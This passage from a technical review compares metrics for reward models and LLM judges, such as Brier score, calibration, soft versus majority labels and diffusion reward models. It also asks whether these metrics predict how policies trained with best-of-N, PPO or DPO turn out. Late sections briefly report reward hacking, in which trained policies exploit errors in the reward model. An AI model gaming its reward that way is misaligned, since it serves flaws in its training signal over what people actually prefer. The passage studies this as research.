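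The researchers could also have rescaled the trained judges' probabilities. The earlier results on cyberbullying labels suggest that this might remove much of the judges' error.

The judge trained with the Brier reward has the best agreement and the lowest squared error on both kinds of label, but two untrained methods have lower ECE. One of them, in which the judge reasons and then writes a number, agrees with the majority on only 79% of pairs. Baan and colleagues described this problem with majority labels.

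The last column, the researchers' "Brier" score, is higher than the error on soft labels for every method, but the gap ranges from 0.018 for the Brier-trained judge to 0.039 for temperature scaling. To see why it varies, take a pair on which a share p̄ prefers the first response and the majority does too. Switching from the soft label to the majority label changes the squared error by

(1 − p̂)² − (p̄ − p̂)² = (1 − p̄)(1 + p̄ − 2p̂)

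When p̄ = 0.7, the change is +0.09 for an exact prediction of 0.7, +0.33 for a prediction of 0.3, and −0.06 for an overconfident prediction of 0.95. Cautious predictions and wrong picks therefore widen the gap. Temperature scaling makes a judge more cautious, and the Brier-trained judge makes the fewest wrong picks.

Judges take both responses as input together, so their output can depend on which response comes first. Bradley-Terry reward models avoid this source of error. The researchers collected each probability in both orders and measured how far the two were from adding up to 1. For Gemma, the average discrepancy was 0.19 after supervised training and 0.10 after training with the Brier reward.

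If a judge's predictions for a pair differ by d between the two orders, averaging them lowers its mean squared error by d²/4. Averaging would reduce the supervised judge's error of 0.097 by at least 0.009, but might reduce the Brier-trained judge's error of 0.076 by only 0.003. Part of the supervised judge's disadvantage therefore comes from sensitivity to order, which a developer can remove by averaging predictions from both orders.

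### Ten votes on few prompts or one vote on many?

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning on many single votes makes better use of a fixed number of labels than supervised training on fewer prompts. The table gives the squared error on soft labels for both base models.

| Training | Prompts × labels | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5,000 × 10 | 0.097 | 0.114 |
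| Supervised, with reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.093 | 0.119 |

The conclusion holds for the Brier reward. With the log reward, the Qwen judge scored slightly worse than the plain supervised judge on every measure, including agreement. In theory, the same prediction maximizes both rewards, apart from the limit on extreme predictions. The researchers suspect that the log reward's large penalties for confident mistakes make training unstable.

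The comparison changes both the training method and the number of prompts. To separate their effects, the researchers also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. This judge beat the untrained one but did worse than the judge trained on 50,000 prompts, which suggests that having more prompts matters a good deal. They didn't try supervised training on the 50,000 single votes. It would probably need a different output format, because a judge trained on votes that are 60% "1" and 40% "0" will most often write "1".

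This result concerns labels, and the computing requirements are very different. During reinforcement learning, the judge wrote 32 answers for every prompt, or at least 1.6 million answers in total. A developer with few labels and plenty of computing power has good reason to collect single votes on many prompts. The developer still needs at least two votes per pair in the test set to correct the measured error for sampling.

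### What the judges' human tests show

The researchers also tested the judges on PandaLM, which has about 1,000 comparisons, each labeled by three human experts. The Gemma judges trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the human majority on 73% to 74% of comparisons. Judges trained with supervision but without reasoning reached 69%, and GPT-4, a much older and larger model, reached 66%.

This shows that training on Gemini's votes helps a judge predict human majorities. The researchers used only majority-based scores, so they didn't test whether the judge predicts human splits. With three votes per comparison, they could have done so by computing the squared error on soft labels and subtracting the part due to sampling.

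In a small experiment on Chatbot Arena data, people preferred Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1 in 43% of 900 comparisons, and the closest of the judges' estimates was about 37%. But a win rate is an average over all the prompts, so a judge can estimate it correctly and still be wrong about most individual pairs.

The researchers also claim that learning to predict splits doesn't harm performance on questions with a correct answer. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of verifiable tasks, their Gemma judge scored 46.6%, between Gemini 1.5 Pro (44.6%) and GPT-4o (50.9%). But the results don't include Gemma's score before training, so they don't show whether training raised or lowered its accuracy.

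### Distances from human ratings

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, predict the spread of ratings that a single response would receive. Their model turns random noise into a set of reward scores, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 different scores. The method doesn't assume that opinions follow a bell curve, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

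They compared these scores with the individual 0-to-4 ratings in HelpSteer2, using three distances for which lower is better. The Wasserstein distance is roughly how many rating points the predicted ratings have to move to match the observed ones. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares of each rating, and can't exceed 2. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence.

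| Rated quality | Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Overall distribution of ratings | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness | One bell curve for all responses | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 |
| Helpfulness | A single value per response | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
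| Correctness | Overall distribution of ratings | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Correctness | One bell curve for all responses | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| Correctness | A single value per response | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

The diffusion model is best on all three distances for helpfulness, but for correctness it loses on two of them to a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every response. Wang and colleagues report these distances only for the diffusion model and simple baselines, not for other distributional reward models such as the mean-variance model that Zhang and colleagues trained, so the table doesn't show whether diffusion itself helps. Two of the helpfulness values for the single-value baseline are identical to those for the bell curve, probably because of a copying error.

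Sampling error accounts for much of the remaining distance. Suppose 10% of annotators would rate a response 2, 60% would rate it 3 and 30% would rate it 4. With only four ratings, a model that predicted these shares exactly would still have an average L1 distance of 0.52 from the observed shares. The size of this effect depends on the prediction, as with the absolute distances discussed earlier, so a small panel can also change which model looks best.

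Ratings of single responses also don't determine a preference fraction. Suppose half the annotators give response A a 4 and half give it a 0, and B gets the same split. If the same people like both responses, nobody has a preference. If those who like A dislike B, the annotators are evenly and strongly divided. Wang and colleagues' model draws its scores for the two responses independently, so it makes the same prediction in both cases.

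The model's scores carry some information about disagreement. They formed separate clusters for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 56% of those whose ratings differed by two or more. Used as a yes-or-no test for disagreement, clustering has an AUROC of about 0.59, similar to that of the weak detectors Zhang and colleagues built.

Wang and colleagues also let the model abstain on pairs for which its two sets of scores overlapped most. When it skipped the most uncertain 30% of pairs, its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons from RMB, a reward model benchmark, rose from 81% to 88%. An ordinary reward model can also abstain when its two scores are close, but Wang and colleagues don't report how much that would improve its accuracy.

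## Do these scores predict how a trained policy behaves?

Accuracy predicts a trained policy's behavior moderately well, and better for best-of-N sampling than for reinforcement learning. There is much less evidence about the Brier score. Whether errors in p̂ should affect the policy at all depends on how developers use the reward model.

### When the size of a reward matters

Errors in p̂ that preserve the order of the rewards don't affect best-of-N sampling, but they can affect reinforcement learning, which also depends on the size of the rewards.

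Suppose a policy gives response A with probability π and B otherwise. The slope of its average reward with respect to the log-odds of A is

π(1 − π)(r_A − r_B)

When annotators split 60/40 on a pair, the correct reward difference is 0.41. A model that predicts 0.95 has a difference of 2.94, so it pushes the policy towards the same response about seven times as strongly.

If a preference model overstates every reward difference by the same factor, the effect is the same as weakening the penalty β for moving away from the starting model, and developers can compensate by raising β. They can't compensate this way if the preference model is overconfident on only some prompts.

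Suppose a policy learns one habit, long answers or short ones, and applies it to two prompts:

| Prompt | Share who prefer the long answer | Correct reward difference | Difference if overconfident on prompt 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | +0.41 | +2.94 |
| 2 | 20% | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Sum | | −0.98 | +1.55 |

The policy learns to write short answers with the correct rewards and long answers with the overconfident ones. Short answers please 40% of people on the first prompt and 80% on the second. Both reward models have perfect accuracy and zero regret, and only their Brier scores differ (0 for the correct model and 0.061 for the overconfident one). Best-of-N sampling would pick the long answer for the first prompt and the short answer for the second with either model.

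Real policies can learn to behave differently on different prompts, so the effect should be weaker in practice. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, also rescale the rewards for each prompt, which removes differences in scale between prompts.

Overconfidence also makes a policy drift further from its starting model for little benefit. In the earlier example, with β = 1 and a starting model that gives both responses equally often, a policy trained on the correct rewards reproduces the 60/40 split, while one trained on the overconfident rewards gives the majority's favourite 95% of the time. Agreement with a random annotator rises only from 52% to 59%, but the KL divergence from the starting model is about 25 times as large. A policy that drifts further has more chances to reach responses that the reward model overrates.

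### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the "gold" model, to represent human preferences, and the other nine as imperfect stand-ins for it. This gave 90 pairs, which aren't independent because they involve only ten models.

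For each pair, they optimised a policy against the stand-in and measured its improvement with the gold model. They divided this by the improvement from optimising against the gold model. If the two improvements are 1.5 and 2, the ratio is 0.75. They call this ratio "policy regret", but it is unrelated to regret as defined earlier, and higher is better.

They used best-of-N sampling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table shows how strongly accuracy on RewardBench correlated with the ratio.

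| Use of the reward model | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PPO | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Policies optimised against reward models of similar accuracy could still differ a lot. To see what accuracy should imply in the simplest case, Wen and colleagues assume that a model's reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. They solve the resulting equations numerically, but there is a short exact formula. If a is the accuracy and d is the average gain in true reward per unit of the model's reward, then

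d = cos²(π(1 − a))

where π is the usual constant. An accuracy of 60% gives d = 0.10, 75% gives 0.50 and 90% gives 0.90.

This formula can't explain some outliers in the best-of-N results. The true reward hardly fell as N grew with one gold model, but with another it fell for nearly all the stand-ins, including some about as accurate as stand-ins in the first case. Independent noise would slow the rise in true reward but wouldn't reverse it.

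One likely reason is that accuracy averages over all kinds of pairs, while a strongly optimised policy mostly produces responses near the top of the reward model's range. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when measured on pairs of a highly ranked and a middling response. For best-of-N, which usually changes the policy less, it predicted results best on pairs of a middling and a poor response.

Wen and colleagues also tried other metrics on a test set with five responses per prompt. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the best-of-N results and 0.67 with the PPO results, while the correlations for expected calibration error were only 0.17 and 0.06. These results don't show that calibration is unimportant for reinforcement learning in general. Multiplying all the rewards by five changes the calibration error but not the best-of-N picks. It doesn't change which policy is best under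 PPO either, because Wen and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero.

The gold model is also a single reward function, so the experiment can't show how well a policy serves people who disagree. The reward models differ only in how much random noise their training labels contained. The reward models that developers choose between also have systematic errors, such as a bias towards long answers, which may make the policies trained on them harder to predict.

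### Which metrics predicted human votes

A better test is to train policies and ask people which they prefer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this with nine reward models to validate Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark behind the LMArena article discussed earlier.

The researchers sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and took the rejected response from a randomly chosen rank, which was the same for every reward model. They then trained a policy on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preferred and rejected responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

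Users of Chatbot Arena compared these nine policies and three unmodified models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days. The policies' Elo ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, so the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four policies rated slightly below the model they had started from (1178), though these differences were within the margin of error.

Accuracy on PPE's human preference labels was the best predictor of these ratings. Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations, and the figures in their tables give 0.71 for overall accuracy. With nine policies, even a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one domain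 during training.

The rank correlation between a reward model's ordering of 20 language models and the human ordering had almost no relation to the policies' ratings. PPE's "Brier score" also measures something about the ranking of language models, namely confidence in it, and not confidence about preferences between two responses. Its correlation with the ratings, again calculated from the paper's tables, is −0.06. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B tied for the best Brier score of the nine (0.07) but had the lowest accuracy (56.6%), and its policy had one of the lowest ratings.

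This design favored accuracy because DPO used only each reward model's ranking of the responses. Rescaling a model's rewards would have produced the same training pairs and the same policy, so the experiment couldn't detect harm from overconfidence that leaves the ranking unchanged.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. However, Frick and colleagues had chosen popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation unreliable. The correlation could still be positive across both good and bad models. But among leading models, a higher RewardBench score was no reason to expect a better policy.

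### Best-of-N is easier to predict than PPO

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2, which scores reward models by whether they pick the correct response, on a much wider range of models. They generated 16 responses per prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average performance of the responses they picked on seven tasks, including math, coding and factual questions.

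The Factuality domain had the highest correlation. Ties had one of the lowest, although it is the only domain whose score depends on the size of reward differences. The researchers say that none of the seven tasks directly tests what Ties measures. It also makes sense that the size of reward differences would matter little in best-of-N sampling.

The link was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model against 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks, which was 54.1 before training. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, with average task scores close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO.

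Some of the top-scoring reward models produced much worse policies when they were built from a different branch of the model family than the policy, or when their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap for reward models with a different starting point from the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

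A 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues found that training results depend on how much a reward model's scores vary among the policy's own responses. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy gets only a weak training signal. A reward model that correctly predicts close splits between annotators will have small reward differences, so developers may need a lower β or longer training to get the same effect.

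Most of these tasks have checkable answers, so the results provide little evidence about policies for prompts where people want different things.

### Soft labels in best-of-N and PPO

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, from May 2026, compares reward models trained on soft and majority labels and then optimises policies against them. It uses about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, 9,000 from HelpSteer2, 20,000 from HelpSteer3 and 40,000 from PersonalLLM. The researchers discarded evenly split pairs, so the data lacks the cases where annotators disagree most.

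Besides ordinary Bradley-Terry models, they trained Gaussian models, which resemble the mean-variance models that Zhang and colleagues trained. If a response's reward has mean r and standard deviation s, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons between responses can't determine the scale. The paper solves this by adding two labels per response, called anchors, which record whether the response's quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one.

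Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 16% chance of exceeding the second, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

The table shows results for the models trained on MultiPref from a 3-billion-parameter language model, the version used in the policy experiments. The PPE columns use single human votes, so always predicting 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.25.

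| Reward model | RewardBench: accuracy | RewardBench: squared error | PPE: accuracy | PPE: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| Gaussian | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| Gaussian with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |

The anchored model does best on RewardBench, where one response is labelled correct. On human votes, the plain soft-label model does slightly better than the anchored model, while the majority-label model does worse than always predicting 0.5. With a smaller language model (1 billion parameters), soft and majority labels gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other on PPE for all four datasets, but majority labels gave a clearly higher squared error for three of them.

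One existing reward model and two DeepSeek language models, rather than annotators, supplied the anchors. That reward model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. The anchored models therefore had information about quality that the other models lacked, which could explain much of their advantage. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same extra labels would have been a fairer comparison.

For the policy experiments, the researchers used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and judged its responses to 500 prompts with another reward model, UltraRM-13b. The anchored models did best in both best-of-N sampling, with N up to 64, and PPO, but the researchers report these results only in charts.

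Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation s from each mean reward improved best-of-N results further. This can change the order of the responses. For example, one response might have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1, and another a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has the higher mean, but subtracting 1.28 standard deviations gives −0.28 and 0.54, so the second ranks higher.

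The comparison between the other three models (soft-label, majority-label and plain Gaussian) is more informative about the size of rewards. All three did about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but under PPO the majority-label and Gaussian models soon produced worse policies. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward.

This would be expected if overconfidence does little harm until the size of the rewards matters. The majority-label model had larger reward differences than the soft-label one, and the scale of the Gaussian model's means was arbitrary. But all the models used the same KL coefficient, 0.02, which restrains a policy less when reward differences are larger. Tuning the coefficient separately for each reward model might have removed some of the difference.

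The Brier score alone wouldn't have predicted these results. The Gaussian model's squared error on human votes was only 0.006 higher than the soft-label model's, yet the policy trained on it deteriorated quickly.

### The missing test

None of these four studies tests whether regret or the Brier score against preference fractions predicts policy quality. Frick and colleagues come closest for regret. Their human preference accuracy uses single votes, without ties, so it should rank models in the same order as regret. The correlation of about 0.7 is therefore indirect evidence that regret predicts human ratings after DPO.

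Researchers could run a similar check on the Brier score without training anything new, by computing squared error on the same votes for the same nine reward models. They would first have to rescale the rewards, since not every reward model is trained to produce Bradley-Terry probabilities. To test whether overconfidence harms a policy, they would also need PPO or another method that uses the size of the rewards, with β tuned separately for each model.

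### Pairs don't determine choices among three responses

As an earlier example showed, a model can be right about every pair and still be wrong about people's favourites. The reason is that very different populations can have the same preference fractions. The three below all split 50/50 on every pair of the responses A, B and C:

| Population | Share whose favourite is B | Share who like B least |
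|---|---|---|
| Half rank them A > B > C, half C > B > A | 0% | 0% |
| All six rankings are equally common | 33% | 33% |
| A quarter each: B > A > C, B > C > A, A > C > B, C > A > B | 50% | 50% |

In the first population, B is a compromise that everyone ranks second. In the third, half the people like it best and half like it least. A reward model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has a Brier score and regret of zero in all three cases. It gives the responses equal rewards, so best-of-N sampling would choose between them arbitrarily, and those rewards would not train a policy to favour or avoid B.

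Collecting more votes on pairs doesn't help, because the fractions are already exact. Developers would have to ask the same people to rank three or more responses, or to rate each response separately. Anchors could work if many annotators supplied them, since ratings of B would vary little in the first population and a lot in the third. Labels from a single reward model or judge can't show how people's opinions of B vary.
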